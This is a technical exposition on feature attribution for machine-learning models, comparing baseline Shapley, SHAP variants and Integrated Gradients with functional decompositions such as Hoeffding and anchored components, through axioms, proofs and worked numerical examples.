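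Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions after a change of unit, but not always after these more general changes of scale. *Ordinal proportional cost sharing* (Wang and Zhu, 2002) gives an example from Yves Sprumont. The cost of travelling from two places is $t_1 + \sqrt{t_2} + t_1\sqrt{t_2}$, where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are distances. At $(1, 1)$, Aumann–Shapley sharing assigns 5/3 to the first place and 4/3 to the second. Measuring the journeys by time instead changes the cost to $t_1 + t_2 + t_1t_2$, and at the same point the shares are 3/2 each. Baseline Shapley gives 3/2 each on both scales. Similarly, one network might take a patient's blood marker as input and another the marker's logarithm. If both compute the same forecasts for the same patients, A9 requires the same attributions, as long as the reference value stays at zero on the new scale.

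Economists call this requirement ordinality and used it long before it was applied to models. *Ordinal cost sharing* (Sprumont, 1998) derived the cost-sharing version of baseline Shapley, known as the Shapley–Shubik rule, from an axiom system based on ordinality. Christiansen's paper doesn't cite this literature, but it adds a theorem for functions that can decrease as well as increase, take negative inputs and have jumps.

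Ordinality alone doesn't determine the Shapley method. Koster (1998), in *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing*, lists two other rules that satisfy it, the Moulin–Shenker rule and the ordinally proportional rule. Both use a path that depends on the cost function, so neither is additive. Wang and Zhu explain that the ordinally proportional rule is both ordinal and proportional, which no additive method satisfying the dummy axiom can be. Losing additivity is a considerable drawback when attributing model outputs. An ensemble's output is the average of its members' outputs, but without additivity its attributions need not be the average of theirs.

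A9 is more convincing for some features than for others. A patient's age, body mass index and blood pressure have no common unit, and whether a network receives the side of a square or its area seems to be only a matter of convention. For such features, the exponent 2 in $x_1^2x_2$ reflects a choice of scale, and it's hard to see why feature 1 should get more credit for it. But the electricity meters both count kilowatt-hours, and a proportional bill is attractive because the total depends only on the sum of the readings. A separate nonlinear scale for each person would destroy that dependence. Pixels in an image are also measurements of the same kind. For inputs like these, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's preference for Integrated Gradients is more persuasive, and a defender of Shapley attribution can't settle the issue by citing the theorem.

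Integrated Gradients also violates A7. Let $f_n(x) = \sin(n(x_1 - x_2))/n$. As $n$ grows, the output shrinks to zero everywhere. But on the line from the baseline at the origin to $(1, 1)$, the slope is always 1 in feature 1 and −1 in feature 2, so Integrated Gradients attributes 1 and −1 to them for every $n$. It attributes 0 to both features for the limit, the zero function. An arbitrarily small change in the model's output can therefore change each attribution by 1. Baseline Shapley gives $\sin(n)/n$ and $-\sin(n)/n$, which both tend to zero.

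### The zero point and continuity

The axioms also do not determine the baseline. The theorem uses zero because A9 covers only changes of scale that keep zero in place. To use another baseline $b$, one measures every feature from $b$ and applies the theorem to the shifted model. Strengthening A9 to include shifts would not remove the need to choose a baseline, because no rule would satisfy the stronger axioms. The axioms would still imply the formula above, which depends on the location of zero. In the example $x_1 + x_2x_3$ of the previous section, moving the baseline from the origin to $(1, 1, 1)$ changed every attribution. A method that averages over a spread of baselines must also violate one of the original nine axioms, which a later section examines.

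Extending Shapley's axioms to networks that predict several quantities at once, such as a panel of related health markers, also leads back to ordinary Shapley values. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the axioms hold for games whose worths are vectors, the only possible rule computes Shapley values for each output separately, without taking links between the outputs into account. These axioms still concern the game at one input, so, unlike Christiansen's own theorem, this result doesn't answer his objection.

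EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists Christiansen's paper as a preprint, without a journal version. One of the paper's axioms, A8, needs a more careful statement. The list above says that the contributions are continuous if $f$ is, but Christiansen's formal version requires them to be continuous at each point where $f$ is continuous, even if $f$ is discontinuous elsewhere. His formula does not satisfy this requirement. Let $f(x_1, x_2)$ be 1 when $x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 > 1$, and 0 everywhere else. Near $(1, 1)$, $f$ is zero and therefore continuous. But the contribution of feature 1 includes $\tfrac12 f(x_1, 0)$, which comes from adding feature 1 first. As $x_1$ passes 1, this contribution jumps from 0 to 1/2, and that of feature 2 drops from 0 to −1/2.

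Since the formula is the only candidate, no rule satisfies the nine axioms as literally stated. Reading A8 as a condition only on functions that are continuous everywhere fixes this, and it fits Christiansen's informal explanation of the axiom. The formula satisfies this version of A8 because it combines values of $f$ at points that move continuously with $x$. The theorem still holds, since its proof applies A8 only to continuous functions. The attribution still jumps at $(1, 1)$, even though the model is flat around that input, because it depends on the model's values at $(x_1, 0)$.

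## Reporting the Hoeffding components instead of one number per feature

At $(5, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ equals 216. Feature 1 alone produces 125, feature 2 alone produces 1, and the remaining 90 arises only when both features are present. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients differ only in how they divide the 90. Baseline Shapley assigns 45 to each feature, while Integrated Gradients assigns 55 to feature 1 and 35 to feature 2. An explanation could instead report all three amounts and leave the 90 undivided. This requires no axiom about fair shares, because the model and the removal operator determine the three amounts.

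These amounts are the components of the anchored decomposition at this input, and one can report Hoeffding components in the same way. Components are also more stable across inputs than attributions. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, stress that two cases that share some feature values get the same explanation for every effect involving only those features. For example, two patients of the same age get the same main effect of age, but their Shapley attributions for age can differ because their other features differ.

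### Shapley values as sums of components

The link between the two kinds of explanation runs through an idea that the game theorist John Harsanyi published in 1963. The Harsanyi dividend of a coalition is the part of its worth that its smaller coalitions don't already account for:

$$w(S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} w(T).$$

The empty coalition has the dividend $v(\varnothing)$, a single player has $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$, and a pair has $v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing)$. Moving the sum to the other side gives

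$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} w(T).$$

Only one set of numbers $w$ satisfies this for every $S$, because the first equation determines the dividends one at a time, starting with the smallest coalitions.

Fix an input $x$, assume independent features, and let $v(S)$ be the expected output given $x_S$. Then $v(S)$ is the sum of all Hoeffding components whose features lie within $S$, so $v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} f_T(x_T)$. The dividends satisfy the same equation, and its solution is unique. Therefore the components at $x$ are the dividends of the SHAP game at $x$, with $w(S) = f_S(x_S)$.

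To get from dividends to Shapley values, let the players enter a room in random order again. The worth of the players inside is the sum of the dividends of all groups that are completely inside. A group's dividend therefore enters the total when its last member arrives, and the marginal contribution of player $i$ is the sum of the dividends of the groups that $i$ completes. Each member of a group $S$ is equally likely to be the last to arrive, with probability $1/|S|$. Averaging over all orders gives

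$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{f_S(x_S)}{|S|}.$$

For three features, Herren and colleagues write this as $\phi_1 = f_1 + \tfrac12(f_{12} + f_{13}) + \tfrac13 f_{123}$. Each feature gets its whole main effect, half of every interaction with one other feature, a third of every interaction with two others, and so on. Game theorists had the formula by 1997, and explainability researchers rediscovered it several times, as Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*.

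### The same algebra for other removal operators

The removal operator determines the dividends, but Shapley attribution always splits each one equally among its features, because the argument about arrivals works for any game. If removed features take baseline values, the dividends are the components of the anchored decomposition. In the earlier example $x_1 + x_2x_3$ with baseline $(1, 1, 1)$, the interaction $(x_2 - 1)(x_3 - 1)$ is 0 at $(0.5, 1, -1)$, so the attributions −0.5, 0 and −2 are the main effects. The formula in Christiansen's theorem uses a baseline of zero and adds an equal share of $f(0)$ to each feature's attribution.

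If the features are dependent and $v$ is the conditional expectation, the dividends still exist and Shapley attribution still splits them equally. But they are no longer orthogonal, so they aren't Hoeffding components. Herren and colleagues added a footnote saying this because earlier versions of their paper had not distinguished the two claims.

Some removal operators don't produce a decomposition. Bordt and von Luxburg call the necessary condition subset compliance, which requires that $v(N) = f(x)$ and that $v(S)$ depend only on the values of the features in $S$. The baseline, interventional and conditional value functions all comply. Blurring parts of an image doesn't, because the blurred value of a pixel still depends on its original value, so $v(S)$ varies with pixels outside $S$. One can still compute dividends at each input, but the dividend of $S$ may then depend on features outside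 $S$.

The correspondence also holds in reverse. Given any way of writing $f$ as a sum of functions $g_S(x_S)$, Bordt and von Luxburg define $v(S)$ as the sum of all $g_T$ with $T \subseteq S$ and show that the dividends of this game are the $g_S$. Choosing a compliant removal operator is therefore the same as choosing a decomposition, and someone who reports components still has to make that choice. Sarpong and Commey use Integrated Gradients to explain $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with two baselines, and the attributions change from 1/2 and 1/2 at $(0, 0)$ to 0 and 1 at $(1, 0)$. The components change just as much, since with the first baseline the output of 1 is entirely an interaction, and with the second it is entirely a main effect of feature 2.

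For the same reason, components need not match the terms of a formula. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) uses $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ to argue that a faithful method must separate the individual effect $x_1$ from the interaction $x_1x_2^2$. Anchoring at zero gives exactly these components, but the Hoeffding decomposition does not. If $x_2$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the average of $x_2^2$ is 1/3, so the Hoeffding main effect of feature 1 is $\tfrac43 x_1$ and the interaction is $x_1(x_2^2 - \tfrac13)$. The anchored decomposition is more faithful here if the components should match the written terms, while the Hoeffding main effect is right if it should give the average output for each value of $x_1$.

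### What the attributions at one input hide

Let $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ and $g(x) = 2x_1x_2$, with both features independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Then $f$ has only main effects and $g$ has only an interaction. The table gives their components and attributions at two inputs.

| Input | Function | Main effects of features 1 and 2 | Interaction | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
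| $(1, 1)$ | $2x_1x_2$ | 0 and 0 | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| $(1, -1)$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 and −1 | 0 | 1 and −1 |
| $(1, -1)$ | $2x_1x_2$ | 0 and 0 | −2 | −1 and −1 |

At $(1, 1)$ the attributions are identical. If $x_2$ changes to −1 and $x_1$ stays at 1, the attribution to feature 1 stays at 1 under $f$ but becomes −1 under $g$. Nobody could predict this from the attributions at $(1, 1)$ alone. The components at $(1, 1)$ differ between the two models and show that the effect of feature 1 under $g$ depends on feature 2.

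With more features, many more models share the same attributions. For ten features, the decomposition has 1,023 components besides the constant, and Shapley attribution reduces them to ten numbers. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a feature can get an attribution of zero while taking part in several effects, if effects with different signs cancel.

Hiabu and colleagues consider the function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3. At $(1, -0.7)$, the interventional SHAP value of feature 1 is 0 because its main effect of 0.4 is canceled by half of the interaction of −0.8. Interaction alone can produce such misleading values, although Hiabu and colleagues attribute them to correlation and interaction together. If the features are independent, the SHAP value of feature 1 is $x_1 + x_1x_2$, which is 0 whenever $x_2 = -1$, even though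 the main effect of feature 1 is $x_1$.

They also decomposed a boosted-tree model that forecasts bicycle rentals from the time of day, the weather and other data. The SHAP values for a given hour varied widely between cases, while the main effect of the hour was a single curve with peaks at commuting times. The working-day feature had no main effect but interacted strongly with the hour. On working days, people rented more bicycles in the morning and fewer at night and around noon. There was also a three-way interaction, in which the hour and the temperature influenced each other more on non-working days. A SHAP value for "working day" combines the effects of both interactions in one number.

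Components can also help remove a feature from a trained model. In a simulation by Hiabu and colleagues, men work 40 hours a week on average and women 30, everyone earns one unit per hour, and men get 20 units extra. A model trained on sex and hours put the median salaries of men and women 29.79 apart. Retraining it without sex left the gap at 29.79, because the model could infer sex from hours. Dropping every component that involves sex reduced the gap to 10.57, close to the 10 that the difference in hours explains. Dropping components therefore worked better than retraining, but the simulation doesn't show that it works better than subtracting the SHAP value for sex. The true salaries are additive, so the two methods would have had about the same effect. If sex also interacted with hours, subtracting its SHAP value would leave half of that interaction in the prediction.

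### Attributions at every input

The pair $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1x_2$ is convincing because it compares attributions at one input. If $x$ varies, the attributions become functions, $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the first model and $x_1x_2$ twice for the second, and nobody would confuse them. In general, efficiency holds at every input, so

$$f(x) = f_\varnothing + \phi_1(x) + \dots + \phi_d(x).$$

The attribution functions and the constant together determine the whole model, including every component. With independent features, $\phi_i$ alone is enough to recover all components that involve feature $i$. Averaging $\phi_i$ over the other features leaves $f_i(x_i)$, because every interaction averages to zero. For an interaction $f_S$ with $i \in S$, applying the alternating sum that defines the component to $\phi_i$ instead of $f$ gives $f_S/|S|$, and multiplying by $|S|$ recovers $f_S$. The information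 is therefore lost by looking at the attributions for only one input, not by the equal split itself.

Many SHAP users plot a feature's attributions for many inputs against the feature's value. If the features are independent, the average height of the points at each value is the main effect, and the vertical scatter comes from interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg made such plots of age for a nearest-neighbor classifier that predicts income, and found that the scatter shrank as they reported more of the interactions separately.

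Hiabu and colleagues anticipate this defence. They answer first that a plot over all cases doesn't correct the misleading value in any one case, and that a patient who receives a single forecast has no plot. That seems right. Their second answer is that two models can agree wherever there are data and still get different SHAP values, because interventional SHAP also evaluates a model on combinations of feature values that never occur. But their own components are alternating sums of the same averages, so they depend on the same unrealistic inputs. The objection is therefore to the removal operator, and it applies to both kinds of explanation.

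There is also a class of models for which attributions lose nothing even at one input. Suppose that $f(x) = c + g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$, with no interactions. Under interventional SHAP, learning $x_i$ replaces the average of $g_i$ by $g_i(x_i)$ in the expected output, whatever else is known. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ is therefore always

$$\phi_i(x) = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)].$$

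This doesn't require independent features, because each average involves only one feature. Conditional SHAP has the same guarantee only when the features are independent. Bordt and von Luxburg prove the interventional result as part of a more general theorem about models with interactions among up to a given number of features. They also checked it on an additive model of commuting data, using the standard Kernel SHAP software. The estimated attributions lay almost exactly on the curve of the model's component, including its jumps. So components give more information than interventional SHAP only where a model has interactions, and how much more depends on how large the interactions are.

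### Reporting some of the interactions

Fumagalli and colleagues classify explanation methods by the feature distribution and by how much of the interactions they include. For a single feature, they distinguish three effects. The pure effect $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$ is the main effect alone. The full effect $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$ includes every component that involves the feature, undivided. The partial effect is the Shapley value. For feature 1 at $(1, 1)$, all three are 1 under $x_1 + x_2$, but under $2x_1x_2$ they are 0, 2 and 1. Reporting the pure and full effects next to the attribution would thus have exposed the interaction with little extra computation.

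They illustrate this with a language model that rates how positive a text is. In the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the word "but" had a negative pure effect and a positive Shapley value. The signs differ because "but" interacted positively with both "bad" and "enjoyable". This makes sense, since "but" leads readers to discount what came before.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines disagreement between explanations of the same kind as a difference in the distribution that replaces absent features or in how much of the interactions they include. This definition leaves out the dispute over $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, where Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients use the same baseline and both distribute the whole interaction of 90, but in different shares. How to divide an interaction is a third choice, and the framework covers it only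 in part because, as Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge, some gradient methods work at a finer level than its components. Someone who reports the interaction whole avoids this choice but still has to choose the distribution.

The $n$-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg assign a number to every group of up to $n$ features. They are the Shapley values when $n = 1$ and the full list of components when $n = d$. For $n$ in between, the numbers also include parts of interactions among more than $n$ features. With three features and $n = 2$, for example, the number for the pair of features 1 and 2 is $f_{12} + \tfrac12 f_{123}$, and the number for feature 1 is $f_1 - \tfrac16 f_{123}$. The negative term is there because the three pairs together include $\tfrac32 f_{123}$, which is more than the whole three-way interaction. The number for feature 1 therefore equals its main effect only if $f_{123}$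 is zero at this input.

### Splitting the variance

The same algebra applies to the variance of a model's output over all inputs. In 2014 the statistician Art Owen studied the game in which the worth of a set of features is the variance it explains, $v(S) = \operatorname{Var}\,\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]$. If the features are independent, the components are orthogonal and their variances add up, so the dividend of $S$ is $\operatorname{Var} f_S(X_S)$. Feature $i$ therefore gets

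$$\sum_{S \ni i} \frac{\operatorname{Var} f_S(X_S)}{|S|}.$$

*Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* gave this quantity its usual name, the Shapley effect. It lies between the feature's first-order Sobol' index, which counts only the variance of its main effect, and its total Sobol' index, which counts the variance of every component that involves the feature.

In the example $x_1 + x_2x_3$ from the background section, the main effect has variance 1/3 and the interaction 1/9. Feature 2 has a first-order index of 0, a Shapley effect of 1/18 and a total index of 1/9. Over all three features, the first-order indices add up to 1/3, the total indices to 5/9, and the Shapley effects to 4/9, which is the output variance. Variances are never negative, so effects can't cancel here as they can at a single input. But each Shapley effect still merges a feature's main effect with its share of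 the interactions. Rabitti and Borgonovo extended the measure in *A Shapley--Owen Index for Interaction Quantification* because it gave no information about interactions.

Fumagalli and colleagues examined a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices. Median income had almost no main effect on the output variance but a large full effect, mostly through interactions involving latitude and longitude, so a reader who saw only its main effect would have dismissed the feature.

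### The cost of $2^d$ components, and the case for one number

Listing every component is rarely practical, because there are as many components as coalitions and most people who ask why a model made a forecast want a short answer. Fumagalli and colleagues consider so many coefficients hard to interpret and give this as a reason to summarise them with Shapley values.

Advocates of decompositions reply that most components are small. On the data sets and models that Ferrere and colleagues tested, main effects and interactions between two features often captured most of the output variance. Herren and colleagues adapt an algorithm by Giles Hooker that adds components for single features, then pairs, then larger groups, until they account for a chosen share of the variance. If it doesn't stop early, large interactions are present and Shapley values estimated from a few coalitions may be unreliable.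 *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruder option, which is to report the main effects and combine everything else into one remainder. This at least shows how much of the output the main effects leave unexplained.

Listing the components takes more values of $v$ than computing Shapley values, even if the list stops at pairs. If a model has no larger interactions, the Shapley value of a feature is halfway between its pure and its full effect. Computing all attributions for a hundred features then takes $2d + 2 = 202$ values of $v$, while listing all main effects and pair interactions takes 5,051. The Shapley values of such a model can be computed from the smallest and largest coalitions alone. The sampling scheme in the SHAP software begins with these coalitions, which is why it works well for such models,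 as Herren and colleagues show.

The components are also hard to estimate, because each value of $v$ is usually an average over data. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on chequerboard functions, which each consist of a single interaction among a known number of features. Using up to a million samples per value of $v$, they could estimate an interaction among three features precisely. They could detect one among seven, but estimating it precisely would have needed prohibitively many samples. With too few samples, the estimates falsely showed effects for smaller groups of features.

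Tree models can avoid part of this computation. Hiabu and colleagues give an example with two trees, one using features 1 and 2 and the other using features 3, 4 and 5. Decomposing each tree separately takes 10 averages, while treating the model as a single function of five features takes 31. An ordinary neural network feeds all its inputs into the same layers and has no such separate parts. Hiabu and colleagues consider the complete decomposition infeasible for such models when they have many features.

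Herbinger and colleagues shorten the explanation in a different way, by dividing the inputs into regions where interactions are small. One of their examples contains the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is either −1 or 1 with equal probability and $x_1$ averages zero. The main effect of feature 1 is zero over all inputs, but it is $3x_1$ among inputs with $x_2 = 1$ and $-3x_1$ among those with $x_2 = -1$. Within each region the pure, partial and full effects agree, so one number per feature is enough if the reader is also told the input's region. The method works well if a few splits remove most of the interaction, but a smooth product such as $2x_1x_2$ keeps some interaction in every region, however small the region.

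Sometimes, though, the user needs a complete division among the features, and a list of components doesn't provide one. In Christiansen's example of the shared electricity bill, $20 + 10\sqrt{x_1 + x_2}$ with meter readings of 9 and 16, the components with baseline zero are a fixed charge of 20, main effects of 30 and 40, and an interaction of −20, which is the saving from sharing a contract. These four numbers describe the bill better than two totals do, but the household still has to decide how to divide the saving. An analyst who must rank features or divide a fixed amount of variance among them has the same need, which is part of Owen and Prieur's case for the Shapley value as a measure of importance. For such uses, splitting each interaction equally among its features is at least a definite rule, and it is the one that follows from Shapley's axioms.

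## Which properties of a model each decomposition keeps

The components of a model depend on the removal operator, so even the full set may not resemble the model. Christiansen describes his nine axioms as preserving the structure of functions, and one could say the same for the Hoeffding decomposition, but a model has many kinds of structure. It may ignore a feature, add one feature to the others without interaction, treat two features alike, respond continuously to its inputs, or be piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. For each property, we can test whether every model that has it also gets an explanation that has it.

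Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, built a framework for such tests. They treat an attribution method as a map that takes the model $f$ and a set of features and returns a function whose value at $x$ is the attribution to that set. They write $P_T(f)$ for the function that remains after removing the features in $T$, so the value function is $v(S) = P_{\bar S}(f)(x)$. The framework only requires removal to be subset-compliant, as defined in the previous section. The three operators behind the versions of SHAP meet this requirement, as do methods that retrain the model without some features. The framework does not cover Integrated Gradients because that method uses gradients instead of removing features.

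They then state four functional axioms:

- Functional null: if $f$ doesn't depend on feature $i$, then the attribution to $i$ is zero at every input, and so is every interaction that includes $i$.
- Functional dummy: if $f$ is a function of $x_i$ plus a function of the other features, then the attribution to $i$ depends on $x_i$ alone, and every interaction that includes $i$ is zero.
- Functional symmetry: if swapping features $i$ and $j$ never changes the output of $f$, they get equal attributions at every input where their values are equal.
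- Functional anonymity: relabelling the features relabels the attributions and has no other effect.

Many authors, including Sundararajan and Najmi, call the first of these "dummy". Gevaert and Saeys use the axioms to describe what a method guarantees, and don't claim that every good method must satisfy them.

### What axioms about games miss

Each functional axiom has a counterpart among the axioms for games, and every Shapley attribution satisfies the counterparts. The functional versions can still fail. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, so that the expected value of either feature, given the other, is $\rho$ times the other's value. Take the model $f(x) = x_1$, which ignores feature 2. Under conditional removal, the game at $x$ is

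$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \quad v(\{1\}) = x_1, \quad v(\{2\}) = \rho x_2, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = x_1,$$

and the attribution to feature 2 is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12(\rho x_2 - 0) + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_1) = \tfrac12\rho x_2.$$

Feature 1 gets the rest, $x_1 - \tfrac12\rho x_2$. When $\rho = 0.8$ and the input is $(0, 1)$, the model outputs 0, its mean, but conditional SHAP assigns −0.4 to feature 1 and 0.4 to feature 2, which the model never uses.

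Shapley's axioms hold here, but they don't require feature 2 to receive zero attribution. It is not a dummy player, since learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8. Under conditional removal, a feature can change $v$ without changing $f$.

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction, when a feature the model uses gets zero attribution. Gevaert and Saeys consider $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(0, 2)$ with a baseline of zero. Feature 1 already has its baseline value at this input, so adding it to any coalition leaves the output unchanged and it gets zero. At $(1, 2)$ it does make a difference, because feature 1 alone raises the output from 0 to 1.

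For additivity, take $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ with the same two correlated features. Each feature alone is worth $(1 + \rho)$ times its value, because it also predicts part of the other. The interaction is therefore

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing) = -\rho(x_1 + x_2),$$

although the model has no interaction at all. The two main effects count the shared information twice, and the interaction takes it out again. The single attributions don't hide the problem either. Feature 1 gets $x_1 + \tfrac12\rho(x_1 - x_2)$, which varies with $x_2$, so conditional SHAP violates the functional dummy axiom too. (In print, Gevaert and Saeys give the first example's attribution with the wrong sign and the interaction in the second as a constant. Neither slip affects their conclusion.)

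Interventional removal passes both tests. In the first example feature 2 gets nothing, and in the second each feature gets its own value. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, prove a corresponding result for models that predict the risk of an event, such as death, over time. If a feature has no direct effect but depends on one that does, its main effect on the logarithm of the risk is zero under interventional removal and nonzero under conditional removal. Researchers disagree about whether such a feature should get credit, and the next section weighs the arguments.

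A fixed baseline can break symmetry. For $x_1 + x_2$ with the baseline $(0, 1)$ and the input $(2, 2)$, the attributions are 2 and 1, even though the features are interchangeable in the model and have equal values. Sundararajan and Najmi's symmetry axiom assumes equal baseline values, which would make the attributions equal here.

Additivity also depends on the scale of the output, whichever removal operator is used. The Cox model, the standard model in survival analysis, is additive in the logarithm of the risk. Langbein and colleagues show that the risk itself and the probability of survival still have interactions, even when the features are independent. For example, $e^{x_1 + x_2}$ anchored at zero has the interaction $(e^{x_1} - 1)(e^{x_2} - 1)$. Similarly, if a classifier is additive before its last layer turns scores into probabilities, those probabilities have interactions.

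### The interactions a model cannot do without

To tell whether a decomposition adds interactions that the model lacks, we need to know which interactions the model has. The terms in a formula don't determine this, because the same function can be written with different terms. For example, $x_1 + x_2x_3$ equals $2x_1 + (x_2x_3 - x_1)$, where the second term involves all three features.

Gevaert and Saeys define a dependency structure of $f$ as a list of feature sets, none contained in another, such that $f$ is a sum of functions of those sets. The list {1}, {2, 3} is a dependency structure of $x_1 + x_2x_3$. So is the single set {1, 2, 3}, because the sum can have just one term. One structure is smaller than another if each of its sets is contained in a set of the other. Every function has exactly one smallest structure, called its minimal dependency structure, which for $x_1 + x_2x_3$ is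 {1}, {2, 3}.

The proof of uniqueness is by contradiction. If a function $f$ had two different minimal structures, one of them would contain a set $U$ that fits inside no set of the other. The term for $U$, call it $f_U$, equals $f$ minus the other terms of its own structure. Replacing $f$ by its sum under the second structure turns $f_U$ into a sum of terms, none of which involves every feature in $U$. Fixing all features outside $U$ at constants doesn't change $f_U$, which ignores those features, but it leaves each term in the sum depending on only part of $U$. So $f_U$ splits into functions of fewer features, and the structure that contained $U$ was not minimal.

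A decomposition is minimal if it has no unnecessary interactions. That is, if $f$ can be written without any term that contains all the features in $S$, then the components for $S$ and every larger set containing $S$ are zero. The conditional decomposition is not minimal. For example, if $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, it splits $f(x) = x_1$ into the main effects $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the interaction $-x_1$.

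For linear removal operators, a single test decides whether a decomposition is minimal. If $f$ ignores feature $i$, then removing $i$ must change nothing, whatever else has gone already:

$$P_{T \cup \{i\}}(f) = P_T(f) \quad \text{for every } T.$$

Gevaert and Saeys call such a decomposition independence-preserving. To see why the test is enough, we can write $f$ as a sum in the most economical way and apply the alternating sum for the component of $S$ to each term. If a term ignores some feature $k$ in $S$, the contributions from sets with and without $k$ cancel in pairs, as in the proof that Hoeffding components are centred, so only terms that involve all of $S$ can contribute.

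Fixing an ignored feature at its baseline passes the test, and so does averaging over its marginal distribution. Conditioning on the remaining features fails. For $f(x) = x_1$, removing feature 1 leaves $\rho x_2$, and then removing feature 2 leaves 0, so the result changes even though $f$ ignores feature 2.

A minimal decomposition is also additivity-preserving, meaning that a feature whose effect is simply added to the rest of the model has no interaction components. Because Shapley attributions are weighted sums of components, an ignored feature gets zero and an additive feature gets only its main effect. Gevaert and Saeys prove this using a pair of sufficient conditions that combine a property of the decomposition with the matching axiom for games, and they give similar pairs for symmetry and anonymity.

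*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) says that methods that account for dependence between features, including conditional SHAP, probably need extra conditions to satisfy the usual axioms, and reports no known earlier work on the question. The test above gives one such condition for conditional SHAP. A feature that the model ignores gets zero attribution if it is independent of all the other features together, because learning its value then never changes the expected output.

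Minimality rarely rules out any component of an ordinary network's decomposition. A single ReLU unit that gives nonzero weight to every input has an interaction among all of them, and a trained network nearly always does too. Its minimal dependency structure is then the single set of all features, which permits every component. The guarantee is more useful if we allow for small errors. Suppose that a network differs from an additive function by at most $\varepsilon$ at every input. Anchored and interventional removal are linear, so we can treat the additive part and the remainder separately. By minimality, the additive part contributes nothing to the interaction of two features. The remainder contributes an alternating sum of four terms, each at most $\varepsilon$ in size, so the interaction can't exceed $4\varepsilon$. Under conditional removal, the additive part can produce a large interaction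 by itself.

Anchored and Hoeffding components have a further property in common. In both cases one can remove features one at a time, in any order, with the same result. *On the separability of multivariate functions* (2013) gives the general formula for decompositions of this kind:

$$f_S = \prod_{j \in S}(I - P_j)\prod_{j \notin S}P_j\, f,$$

where $I$ leaves a function unchanged. In words, remove every feature outside $S$, and then, for each feature in $S$, subtract what would be left without it. It follows that removing any one of a component's own features turns the component into zero. For Hoeffding components this is the centring condition. For anchored components it means that $f_S$ is zero whenever one of its features has its baseline value, and according to *Constructive Approximation of High-Dimensional Functions with Small Efficient Dimension* (2024), no other decomposition has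 this property.

Interventional removal loses the property when features depend on one another. Gevaert and Saeys use the example $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, where both features have mean zero and $c$ is the average of $x_1x_2$. The method gives the interaction as $x_1x_2 + c$. Decomposing this interaction again yields a constant of $2c$ and a main effect of $-c$ for each feature, so it wasn't a pure interaction by the method's own standard. Drawing each absent feature separately, rather than all from the same row of data, would fix this because the average of $x_1x_2$ would then be zero, but the method would also ignore how the absent features depend on each other.

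### One unit of a neural network

The axioms so far concern features that a model ignores, adds or treats alike. They don't say what shape the components have, and here fixing and averaging give very different results. Consider a network that consists of one ReLU unit,

$$f(x) = \max(0, x_1 + x_2),$$

with independent features, both uniform between −1 and 1.

With the anchor at zero, the main effect of feature 1 is $\max(0, x_1)$. Like the unit itself, it is flat up to a kink and then rises with slope 1. For any ReLU network, all anchored components and all baseline Shapley attributions are piecewise linear, because a piecewise linear function stays piecewise linear when some of its inputs are fixed or when another such function is added or subtracted.

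For the Hoeffding main effect we average over $x_2$. The unit is active when $x_2 > -x_1$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_1] = \frac12\int_{-x_1}^{1}(x_1 + t)\,dt = \frac{(x_1 + 1)^2}{4}.$$

The mean output is 1/3, and the main effect is $(x_1 + 1)^2/4 - 1/3$, a quadratic with no kink. Its slope is $(x_1 + 1)/2$, the proportion of values of $x_2$ for which the unit is active, whereas the unit itself has slope 0 or 1.

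The kink disappears because its position depends on $x_2$. With feature 2 fixed at $b$, the output as a function of $x_1$ is $\max(0, x_1 + b)$, which has its kink at $-b$. Averaging over all $b$ spreads the kinks evenly over the interval. But SHAP software averages over a finite number of background rows, so its result is piecewise linear again, with up to one kink per row. The smoothing effect of averaging is well known in numerical integration, where smooth functions are easier to handle. *On the error rate of conditional quasi-Monte Carlo for discontinuous functions* (2017) cites work by Griebel and others on the smoothness of the Hoeffding components of functions with kinks, and then studies functions with jumps.

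The choice also changes the attributions. At the input $(0.5, -0.5)$ the unit outputs 0.

| | Anchored at zero | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0 | 0.333 |
| Main effect of feature 1 | 0.5 | 0.229 |
| Main effect of feature 2 | 0 | −0.271 |
| Interaction | −0.5 | −0.292 |
| Attribution to feature 1 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| Attribution to feature 2 | −0.25 | −0.417 |

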